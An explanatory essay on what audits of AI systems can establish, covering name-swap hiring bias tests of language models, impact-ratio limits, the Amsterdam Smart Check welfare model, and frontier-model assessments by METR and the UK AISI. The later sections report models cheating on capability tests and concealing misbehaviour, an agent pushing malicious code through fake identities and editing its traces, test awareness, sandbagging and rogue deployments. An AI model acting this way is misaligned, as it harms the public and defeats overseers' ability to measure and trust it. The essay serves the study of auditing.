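Economists developed the method to study human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters reported on about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White names within the same employer.

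*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the same kind of test to 14 large language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The researchers took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers showed each model one candidate at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview. For 13 of the models, they also compared male and female names, in 48,048 pairs.

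The table gives the gap in the share of yes answers for six of the models, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Release | White minus Black names | Male minus female names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | +1.92 (1.71 to 2.13) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) | −5.80 (−6.12 to −5.48) |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 (−2.04 to −1.65) |
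| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 (−1.18 to −0.52) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | −0.63 (−0.85 to −0.42) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | +0.11 (−0.14 to 0.35) |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap, although two of the nine results were weak enough to be chance findings in a study of so many models. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training methods first overcorrected the old bias and then moved closer to neutral. This is plausible, but they did not test the cause, and a single model is limited evidence of how 2023 models behaved in general.

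Their figures also show how little the four-fifths guideline can detect. GPT-3.5-turbo returned "yes" for 91% of candidates, so a gap of about two points gives an impact ratio of roughly 0.98. The model would have passed easily even though it treated identical candidates differently because of their names. Claude 3 Haiku returned "yes" for only a quarter of candidates, so its gap of 5.8 points puts the ratio for men at about 0.79, just under the 0.8 threshold.

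The result of a paired test can depend on what the model is asked to do. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. All five gave estimates that were 1% to 3% higher on average for the male versions. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a recruiter, estimated salaries that were $899 higher on average for men, yet in the test by Gao and colleagues the same model was more likely to invite women to interview.

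The two results are not strictly comparable, because the versions made by Keita and colleagues differed in more than names. For example, a woman might be described as "understanding" and the man as "technical". The researchers repeated the test on 300 résumés with the same descriptions for both sexes. Male names, titles and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the original gap. Varying more than names makes a test more realistic, but it also makes it harder to tell which difference the model responded to.

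Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, changed only the names and used newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Across 40,726 requests in hiring, lending and medical triage, the models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates side by side. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. To check whether their method could detect bias, the researchers planted artificial biases in the triage rankings. The method reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest, so the study is good evidence against large effects of names in these models and weaker evidence against small ones.

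Vohra and Ravikiran found that models ranked the same candidates slightly higher when they appeared at the top of a list than when they appeared further down. This advantage was at least comparable to any effect of race they measured in the rankings, so an auditor who always put the White name first could mistake it for racial bias. The models also ranked candidates as equal whenever their applications differed only in a name, a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, they usually answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. To get informative rankings, the researchers had to hide the comparison among applications of differing quality, with each group appearing equally often at each quality level and list position.

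The supermarket's auditor would run such pairs through the ranking tool itself, with the chain's settings, and check whether changing the name moves a candidate across the cut-off.

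## What does a passed bias audit leave unproved?

Suppose the developer adjusts the supermarket's ranking tool and the chain commissions a new audit. The tool now sends 200 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women to a recruiter. The impact ratio for women is 0.85, above the four-fifths threshold, and the developer advertises that its tool has passed a bias audit. The claim is true, but many readers will take it to mean more than the auditor found.

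A passed audit does not show that the tool treats individuals fairly. A tool that ignored the résumés and picked 20% of men and 20% of women by lottery would get a perfect ratio of 1 but turn down most of the best applicants for no reason. A passed audit also does not show that the tool is fair by another measure, since the measures can conflict.

A pass does not make the tool lawful either. A court may ask whether the employer can justify a requirement that puts one group at a disadvantage, or whether the employer treated a particular applicant worse because of her sex. The court cannot answer either question from the ratio. According to *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026), a Dutch review of statistical methods for measuring discrimination, lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far such methods overlap with the legal test.

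A passed audit also proves nothing about groups that the auditor did not compare. New York's law requires impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, but not by age, so a tool that rejected nearly everyone over 55 could pass. Tomar (2025) points out in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* that the city's rules also let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. With 10,000 applicants, that could exclude a group of 199 people. Ratios based on small numbers are unreliable, but leaving them out means readers learn nothing about how the tool treats that group. Other harms can't be measured by selection rates. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that audits have concentrated on high-stakes uses such as hiring, while AI systems can also stereotype people in everyday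 exchanges.

Checking results by sex and race separately can hide a large gap for a combination of the two. Suppose the supermarket's 2,000 applicants include 500 white men, 500 Black men, 500 white women and 500 Black women. The tool selects 100 people from each of the first three groups and 70 Black women. The ratio is 0.85 for both women and Black applicants, so the tool passes on both counts, even though the ratio for Black women is 0.70.

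Tomar used US census survey data to test how often a method that narrows the gap by race or sex makes matters worse for groups defined by both. This happened in 70% of cases. But two runs of an ordinary model that differed only in their random settings produced the same pattern 55% of the time, so much of the apparent harm was noise. Nearly all the excess over that 55% came from one technique, which sets a separate cut-off for each group to equalise error rates. That technique lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both in the whole population and in the worst-off group, so an auditor who reported only the narrower gap would have recorded an improvement in a model that had become less accurate.

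A result from one employer may not hold at another, even if the tool stays the same. Suppose the tool selects 30% of applicants who have supervised staff and 10% of those who have not. At the supermarket, 50% of the men and 35% of the women have supervised staff, which produces the audited rates of 20% and 17%. At a second employer, 50% of the men but only 20% of the women have, so the rates are 20% and 14% and the ratio falls to 0.70. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that New York's rules still let an employer rely in some circumstances on data from other employers' use of the tool. Similarly, once the developer retrains the model, the audit describes a tool that the chain no longer uses.

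### Missing data on sex, ethnicity and disability

An auditor cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. Many organisations never collect this information, and some people decline to give it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity and health but not sex. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software for New York's audits, and their paper *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) lists data requirements and data reliability among the problems they met.

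The usual workarounds for missing ethnicity data can turn a fail into a pass. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 1,000 applicants from one ethnic group and 150 of 1,000 from another, so the true ratio of their selection rates is 0.75. The employer asks applicants to state their ethnicity voluntarily. Everyone in the first group answers. In the second, 120 of the 150 selected applicants answer but only 510 of the 850 rejected ones do, perhaps because the employer asks again at interview. The second group's selection rate then appears to be 120 out of 630, or 19%, and the measured ratio rises to 0.95. If rejected applicants in the second group were more willing to answer than selected ones, it would be too low.

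The auditor could instead guess ethnicity from names. If the guesses are wrong for a random one in five people in each group, each group's figures will include some people from the other. The apparent selection rates become 19% and 16%, a ratio of 0.84. Real mistakes are unlikely to be random, since people may have names from a spouse or an adoptive family. If the tool reacts to names, the guesses will be most accurate for the people it treats differently, which can exaggerate the gap. The auditor also cannot guess disability from names.

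Synthetic test data, or records of invented applicants, lets auditors test a tool without asking anyone for demographic information. New York's rules allow test data where real records are too few or lack that information. But whoever invents the applicants decides how the groups differ. If the invented men and women have equally long career breaks, a tool that marks people down for such breaks will appear neutral. Among real applicants it may reject more women, because more of them have taken time off to raise children.

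Tomar hid some people's sex and race from the methods and found that this changed which method the audit recommended less often than simply rerunning the audit did. This offers limited reassurance, because Tomar hid the information only while building and adjusting the models. Tomar kept all of it for measuring the gaps, the step where most auditors lack it.

### The EU's rule on sensitive data

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, contains an exception that allows special categories of data to be used to look for bias. The exception originally covered only developers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to developers and deployers of all AI systems. The supermarket chain, as a deployer, may now use such data to look for bias, though the extension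 does not require it to.

The use must be "strictly necessary", a limit that the EU's data protection authorities had urged lawmakers to keep, according to the National Law Review. The chain must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes.
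- Only authorised people have access, and the chain documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The chain deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, shows that these conditions are almost unchanged. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop the chain from giving an outside auditor its applicants' ethnicity records under this exception. The auditor could ask the chain to run the calculations and then check the work, but would have to trust the underlying records more. The exception already applies, while Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the obligations for many high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and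 2028, so developers can start testing before they have to.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for investigation. The city had good reason to be careful. In the national childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm played a part, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and the government resigned in 2021. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated Smart Check with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their story appears as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the technical analysis.

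Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The team left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory group that included benefit recipients, did not. The city dropped some variables in response to the group's criticism, but in March 2022 the group called for an end to the experiment. It argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

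The city itself tested the model for bias by measuring the share of all applicants in each group whom it wrongly flagged, because an unjustified investigation can distress applicants and delay their payments. In 2022 the city tried the first version on about a year of recent applications, and investigators checked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city's caseworkers tended to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often.

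The team then changed the weight of the past cases the model learned from. For non-Western applicants, it gave less weight to cases that had deserved investigation and more to cases that had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. In the next test, the gap by nationality that had threatened the project almost disappeared on the city's chosen measure. But Lighthouse Reports later found that the correction had widened the gap on another measure, the share of flagged people whom the model had flagged wrongly. It had also made the model less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

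In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. It also increased the number of investigations, which it was meant to reduce, and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that warranted one. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased.

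The cause of the reversal is unclear. More than half of the past cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model's cut-off was therefore too low, which would explain why it flagged too many people but not why the flags fell on different groups. Chance may have played a part. If, for illustration, the model had wrongly flagged 120 of 800 men and 146 of 800 women, a 95% interval for the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would run from 0.98 to 1.52, so equal treatment would remain possible. Even so, the city no longer had grounds for calling the model fair. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that it could not "definitely" rule out discrimination.

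A test before deployment is therefore evidence only of how the system performs on the test data. It can justify a limited trial with stopping criteria set in advance, but not a general claim that the system is fair. Amsterdam could also have run the corrected model on new applications without acting on its flags, as it had with the first version. That might have revealed the reversal before anyone faced a wrongful investigation because of it.

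Favourable findings can also remain published after the evidence no longer supports them. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check, lists the model as out of use. Yet after an update in September 2025, the entry still included the claim that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### The case for narrow audits

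A narrow audit can still rule out particular failures. If a tool selected 2,000 of 10,000 men and 1,900 of 10,000 women, a 95% interval for the ratio of women's selection rate to men's would run from 0.90 to 1.01. A large gap between men and women would then be very unlikely for that version and those applicants. An employer about to buy the tool would know more from this audit than from the developer's word alone.

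An audit also gives critics a result to contest. Because Amsterdam had documented its tests and disclosed the model, journalists could check its findings and look for bias it had missed. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the GDPR prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent it their tests and received totals for each group. They had to trust the city to run the tests correctly, and it could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Rotterdam had a similar model, but officials there told Lighthouse Reports that they had never run code to test whether it flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, so outsiders had no official result to dispute.

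Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, objects that careful testing can make a project that should not exist look respectable. He said the city had used every recommended tool and still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". De Koning said the corrected model's fairness allowed the project to continue, which gives the objection some force. The bias test could not settle whether the city should score welfare applicants at all, and city council members learned of the pilot only in the month set for its launch. This is a good reason to make that decision separately and in public, but a weaker reason not to test, since the pilot's results led the city to stop.

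### How to word the report

The audit report should claim only what the auditor tested. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose that every important record in an audit state whether the observation was completed, which population it covers and what it leaves out, with reasons. Tomar would add the number of people whose group is unknown, whether some groups are missing more often than others, results for combinations of groups, and how much the figures change when the auditor repeats the analysis. None of this requires demographic data that the organisation does not already have. For the supermarket, the central paragraph might read:

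From January to June 2026, version 4.2 of the ranking tool, with the chain's own cut-off, sent 200 of 1,000 men (20%) and 170 of 1,000 women (17%) to a recruiter. The impact ratio for women was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 1.02, so the data does not rule out a ratio below 0.8. These figures exclude another 140 applicants who did not state their sex. The auditor did not compare applicants by ethnicity, age or disability, and did not check whether the tool selected the best-qualified people. The result does not cover other employers, other cut-offs or later versions of the tool.

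For a shorter version in its advertisement, the developer could fairly say that an auditor found an impact ratio of 0.85 for women at one employer in the first half of 2026, and link to the full report.

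## What can an audit establish about other risks?

The supermarket's auditor could count how many women the ranking tool had sent to a recruiter. An auditor who wants to know whether an AI model could escape its developer's control or help someone build a biological weapon has nothing similar to count, because these harms are rare or have never happened.

Tests can make up for some of the missing records, but they rule out only fairly common failures. If a model refuses all 300 dangerous requests that an auditor sends it, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, so a million such requests could produce up to 10,000 failures. To lower that limit to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million requests without a failure. The calculation assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, but attackers look for requests that the testers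 did not think of.

### Rules, tests and safety

An auditor can ask whether a frontier developer followed its own safety rules, whether its tests and reasoning are sound, or whether its system is safe. Auditors can usually answer the first question with the most confidence and the last with the least.

A company's rules for managing these risks are normally in a *safety framework*, a document in which the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and says what it will do if a model crosses one. If the framework requires a cyberattack test and a committee's approval before release, the auditor can look for the test results and the signed decision, and check the dates. Because these steps leave records, two competent auditors should usually agree on whether the company followed them. Compliance doesn't show that the framework is adequate, though, since a company can fully comply with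 a weak one.

Judging the tests takes more expertise. A model may do well on questions about pathogens because it knows general microbiology, even if it couldn't make a weapon. The company's conclusions may also go beyond its results. In 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR could reach that conclusion by examining the argument, but the claim could still be true.

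The system's safety depends on how people will use it, including people who want to cause harm, and on how well the safeguards hold up. The auditor also has to rely on the company for many facts. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes between generating facts, for example by testing a model, and analysing existing evidence. He expects outsiders to generate only a small part of the relevant facts, so any errors in the rest will carry over into an overall verdict on safety. Experts also do not agree on how much risk is acceptable or how to estimate it. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on managing frontier risks, and most existing AI standards date from when systems did only one kind of task.

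### Three functions of outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, divides outside assessments into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In *confirmation*, the assessor checks the developer's own work. The assessor can rerun the developer's tests, especially where a model scored just below a danger threshold. This can expose mistakes in how the developer ran a test, but a badly designed test will produce the same misleading result again. Reviewing the design of the tests can reveal that flaw, but not errors in running them. The assessor can also review the whole argument from test results to release decision. That review relies on documents that describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

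In a *robustness* assessment, the assessor chooses different methods from the developer's, such as trying to get around the safeguards as an attacker would. This examines the system's safety more directly and can reveal failures that the developer never thought to test for.

*Supplementation* means that outsiders add expertise or staff to the company's own testing. For example, a developer might hire biologists to design a test. The Forum acknowledges that this work is less about evaluating safety claims, so it is not an independent audit even if it improves the tests. When a company's safety report credits outside experts, readers should check which of these jobs the experts did.

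The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for models far from a danger threshold, and that models close to one may also need robustness testing. This would save effort, but the company's own tests usually determine how close a model appears to be to the threshold. If those tests underestimate the model's risk, the model may also get less outside scrutiny.

### The AI Assurance Levels

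Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can support.

| Level | Access | Duration | Confidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Remote use of several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Limited: relies heavily on the company's statements | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
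| AAL-2 | Partial view of the model's internals; safety records, test logs and staff interviews | Months at least | Moderate: relies mainly on direct evidence | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Full view of all models' internals; authority to examine anything | Several years, with continuous monitoring | High: the conclusion is very likely to be true | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
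| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Continuous | Very high, even if the company is trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might become possible in 2027 with enough investment.

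Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level of auditing in practice at the end of 2025, and few assessments reached it. Most outside evaluators had only the access any user has, and they usually tested a model once and paid little attention to how the company made decisions. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits, but admit that some other fields would not call work at this level an audit.

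Some assessors have since had more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could use the companies' most capable internal models and received non-public information about how staff used them. The assessment was broader than a typical AAL-1 audit, but it covered only one month.

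The levels are still a proposal. An auditor with more time and access would probably find more, but nobody has yet audited the same company at different levels to measure how much more.

### METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model and to a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and received OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR does not state how long it had, which makes it harder to judge how thorough the assessment was.

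METR's main test was meant to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. But GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

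| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than if METR's own test had worked.

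METR did not focus on the model's *alignment*, or whether it reliably acts as its developer intends. It did see cheating, and learned from OpenAI of cases of the model concealing misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, because if OpenAI had noticed and reported such obvious misbehaviour, it would probably notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR said that tests before release cannot settle this, which requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

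This reasoning is defensible, but it means that neither good nor bad behaviour in a test can give lasting reassurance. Noticing a problem also helps only if someone acts on it. The day after METR published its assessment, OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity that preceded the attack on Hugging Face, but staff let the test continue.

OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions or tone, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

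### The UK institute's test incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It does not compete with the companies whose models it tests, though it needs their cooperation to test models with the safeguards off.

In July 2026 AISI ran a routine test of hacking ability, in which AI agents had to solve a challenge such as retrieving protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. To measure the models' full ability, AISI left them connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

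In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

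Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The result should therefore not be read as a 21% chance of misconduct. AISI acknowledges that its set-up partly enabled the behaviour and that it cannot estimate how likely it is elsewhere. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed, so the error does not explain all of the behaviour.

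The incident is good evidence that hands-on testing can reveal problems nobody was looking for. AISI set out to measure hacking skill and also found a willingness to deceive strangers. An auditor who only compared Anthropic's records with its safety framework would probably not have found this. Yet AISI nearly missed it. The behaviour began on 25 July, and nobody noticed until 28 July, when a general security system flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour. It had no live monitoring designed for the test, so members of the public bore some of the risk. AISI (2026) has since reported extensive work on containment and monitoring, and it planned to have METR review the incident independently.

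AISI's researchers also investigated why the model had behaved this way by recreating the test in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed the same problems, though less prominently. A sincere belief that nobody real was involved therefore does not fully explain the behaviour.

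### When a test finds nothing

One successful attack proves that a model can carry out that attack, but a failed attempt proves much less, because someone with more time, better tools or a cleverer prompt might succeed. The Forum lists treating "absence of evidence as evidence of absence" as a common flaw in safety arguments. Brundage and colleagues give an example of a suitably modest conclusion for AAL-1: in a three-week evaluation with remote access, the auditors found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Stating the length of the evaluation and the type of access helps readers judge how much was left untried.

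Assessors can make a negative result more informative in several ways. They can remove the model's safeguards, as METR and AISI did, so that a refusal does not hide an ability. They can spend longer on *elicitation*, which means getting a model to perform at its best. At AAL-2, auditors would also check the model's internals for signs of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance.

An auditor can also test the model on a step that the harmful task requires. If experts agree that making a particular weapon requires a certain laboratory skill, and the model gives useless advice on that skill even after strong elicitation, the auditor has a better reason to think that the model could not help much. This reasoning holds only if the experts identified the step correctly and no other tool or person can supply what the model lacks. It also applies only to the model in its current form.

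### Models that recognise a test

A capability test measures what a model can do, while an alignment test assesses whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity, which AISI calls a significantly harder scientific problem. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that a model that can deceive and knows it is being evaluated could appear harmless in tests and act differently once in use.

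Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol in its alignment tests, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised tests less often, or only mentioned them less often. METR observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that test awareness limits what its alignment tests can establish about a later model, GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so counting written remarks may become a less useful measure of awareness.

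Awareness of testing can also make a model look worse. If Mythos 5 attacked people because it took them for part of a simulation, its developer might argue that it would have behaved better outside a test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such misconduct as important evidence anyway. Their advice is sound, because a model can mistake a real setting for a simulated one. In four other incidents that Anthropic investigated, its models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

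The uncertainty also affects how to interpret progress. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. A lower rate of misconduct in the same kind of test cannot show which explanation is right.

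Apollo Research proposes giving outside evaluators deeper access, including to the model's internals. Evaluators could then look for signs that the model recognises a test without saying so. They could also use *steering*, which alters the model's internal signals while it runs, to see how it behaves when it is less likely to recognise the test. This is more informative than taking the model's written reasoning at face value. But steering may also change other behaviour, so the results may not match what users would see.

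Auditors can also rely less on staged tests. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining incidents from a developer's real internal work and asking whether its agents could get away with serious harm if they tried. An auditor can investigate the second question without first establishing that the agents are well-intentioned. METR took up similar questions in its pilot study of the four companies. The study's main conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. By Shlegeris's account, METR deliberately made the companies hard to compare, so a customer choosing between them could learn little from the study about which one was safer.

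## How much access does an auditor need?

Auditors tend to need more access to answer harder questions. The supermarket's auditor can compare men and women using only the ranking tool's scores. METR had much deeper access when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, but still could not determine whether the model reliably behaves as intended. Companies have serious reasons to refuse deeper access.

### Degrees of access

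*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes its main terms from software testing. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. *Grey-box* access adds limited information from inside the model, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. *White-box* access lets the auditor examine the model's *weights* (the numbers it learned in training) and *activations* (the values it computes while processing an input). *Outside-the-box* access covers material around the model, such as documents, training data and the developer's test results.

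*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on new examples. Casper and colleagues count it as a white-box method, but some companies offer customers a restricted form that does not reveal the weights, so the table places it in the middle.

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Does the ranking tool score a résumé lower when only the name changes? | Did a refusal come from the model or from a separate filter? |
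| Outputs with probabilities, or fine-tuning | Does a dangerous ability return after a little extra training? | Which internal process produces the behaviour? |
| Model internals | Does the model internally register a user's political views? | Did the developer know about a fault before release? |
| Documents, training data and staff | Whose judgments did the developer train the model on? | Does the model behave as the documents describe? |

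An auditor can have one kind of access without another, such as being able to read the training records but not query the model. Whatever access they have, auditors must verify that the system they examine is the one in use.

### The case against outputs alone

A language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor who sees only outputs has to guess which inputs to test. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes black-box tests unreliable for finding unusual failures, such as harmful behaviour triggered by a rare phrase. A developer who knows the test can also correct the model's answers to the test questions without fixing the underlying fault. Nor can the auditor rely on the model's explanations of its answers, because they often do not match how it reached them.

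An auditor with access to a model's internals can search for failures more efficiently, because the internals show which small changes to an input would push the model closer to a failure. A program can use this information to improve an attack step by step. Researchers produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on a public model and then trying them on the closed ones. This supports the case for white-box methods, but it also means that outsiders can sometimes benefit from them without seeing inside the model they want to test.

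A model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects a chatbot tailors its answers to users' politics. Reading its answers can reveal examples, but finding none proves little. If the auditor cannot train a program to distinguish conservative and liberal users from the model's activations, the chatbot is less likely to be treating them differently. Casper and colleagues admit that such methods are imperfect, so a failed attempt may only mean the auditor's program was too weak.

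*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it gives them concrete evidence about the system itself, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Casper and colleagues accept that black-box tests are useful but warn that a weak audit can do harm if regulators see it and look no further. Their paper reviews many methods but does not measure how much each further degree of access improves an audit.

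### What data and computing power can replace

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026) reported measurements for three audit tasks. Sarah Cen also co-wrote the 2024 defence of black-box access. For each task, the researchers trained a *probe*, a small neural network that does the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model the probe had access to, how many queries or examples it had, and its size, which they used to measure computing power. A neural network processes an input in successive layers, so they could reveal the final output first and then the hidden layers behind it, one at a time.

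The first task was to estimate the gap between two groups in a model's average predictions, using 1,650 small models trained on artificial data. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for all but the smaller probes. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, while more access to the model reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor mainly needs to see enough of them.

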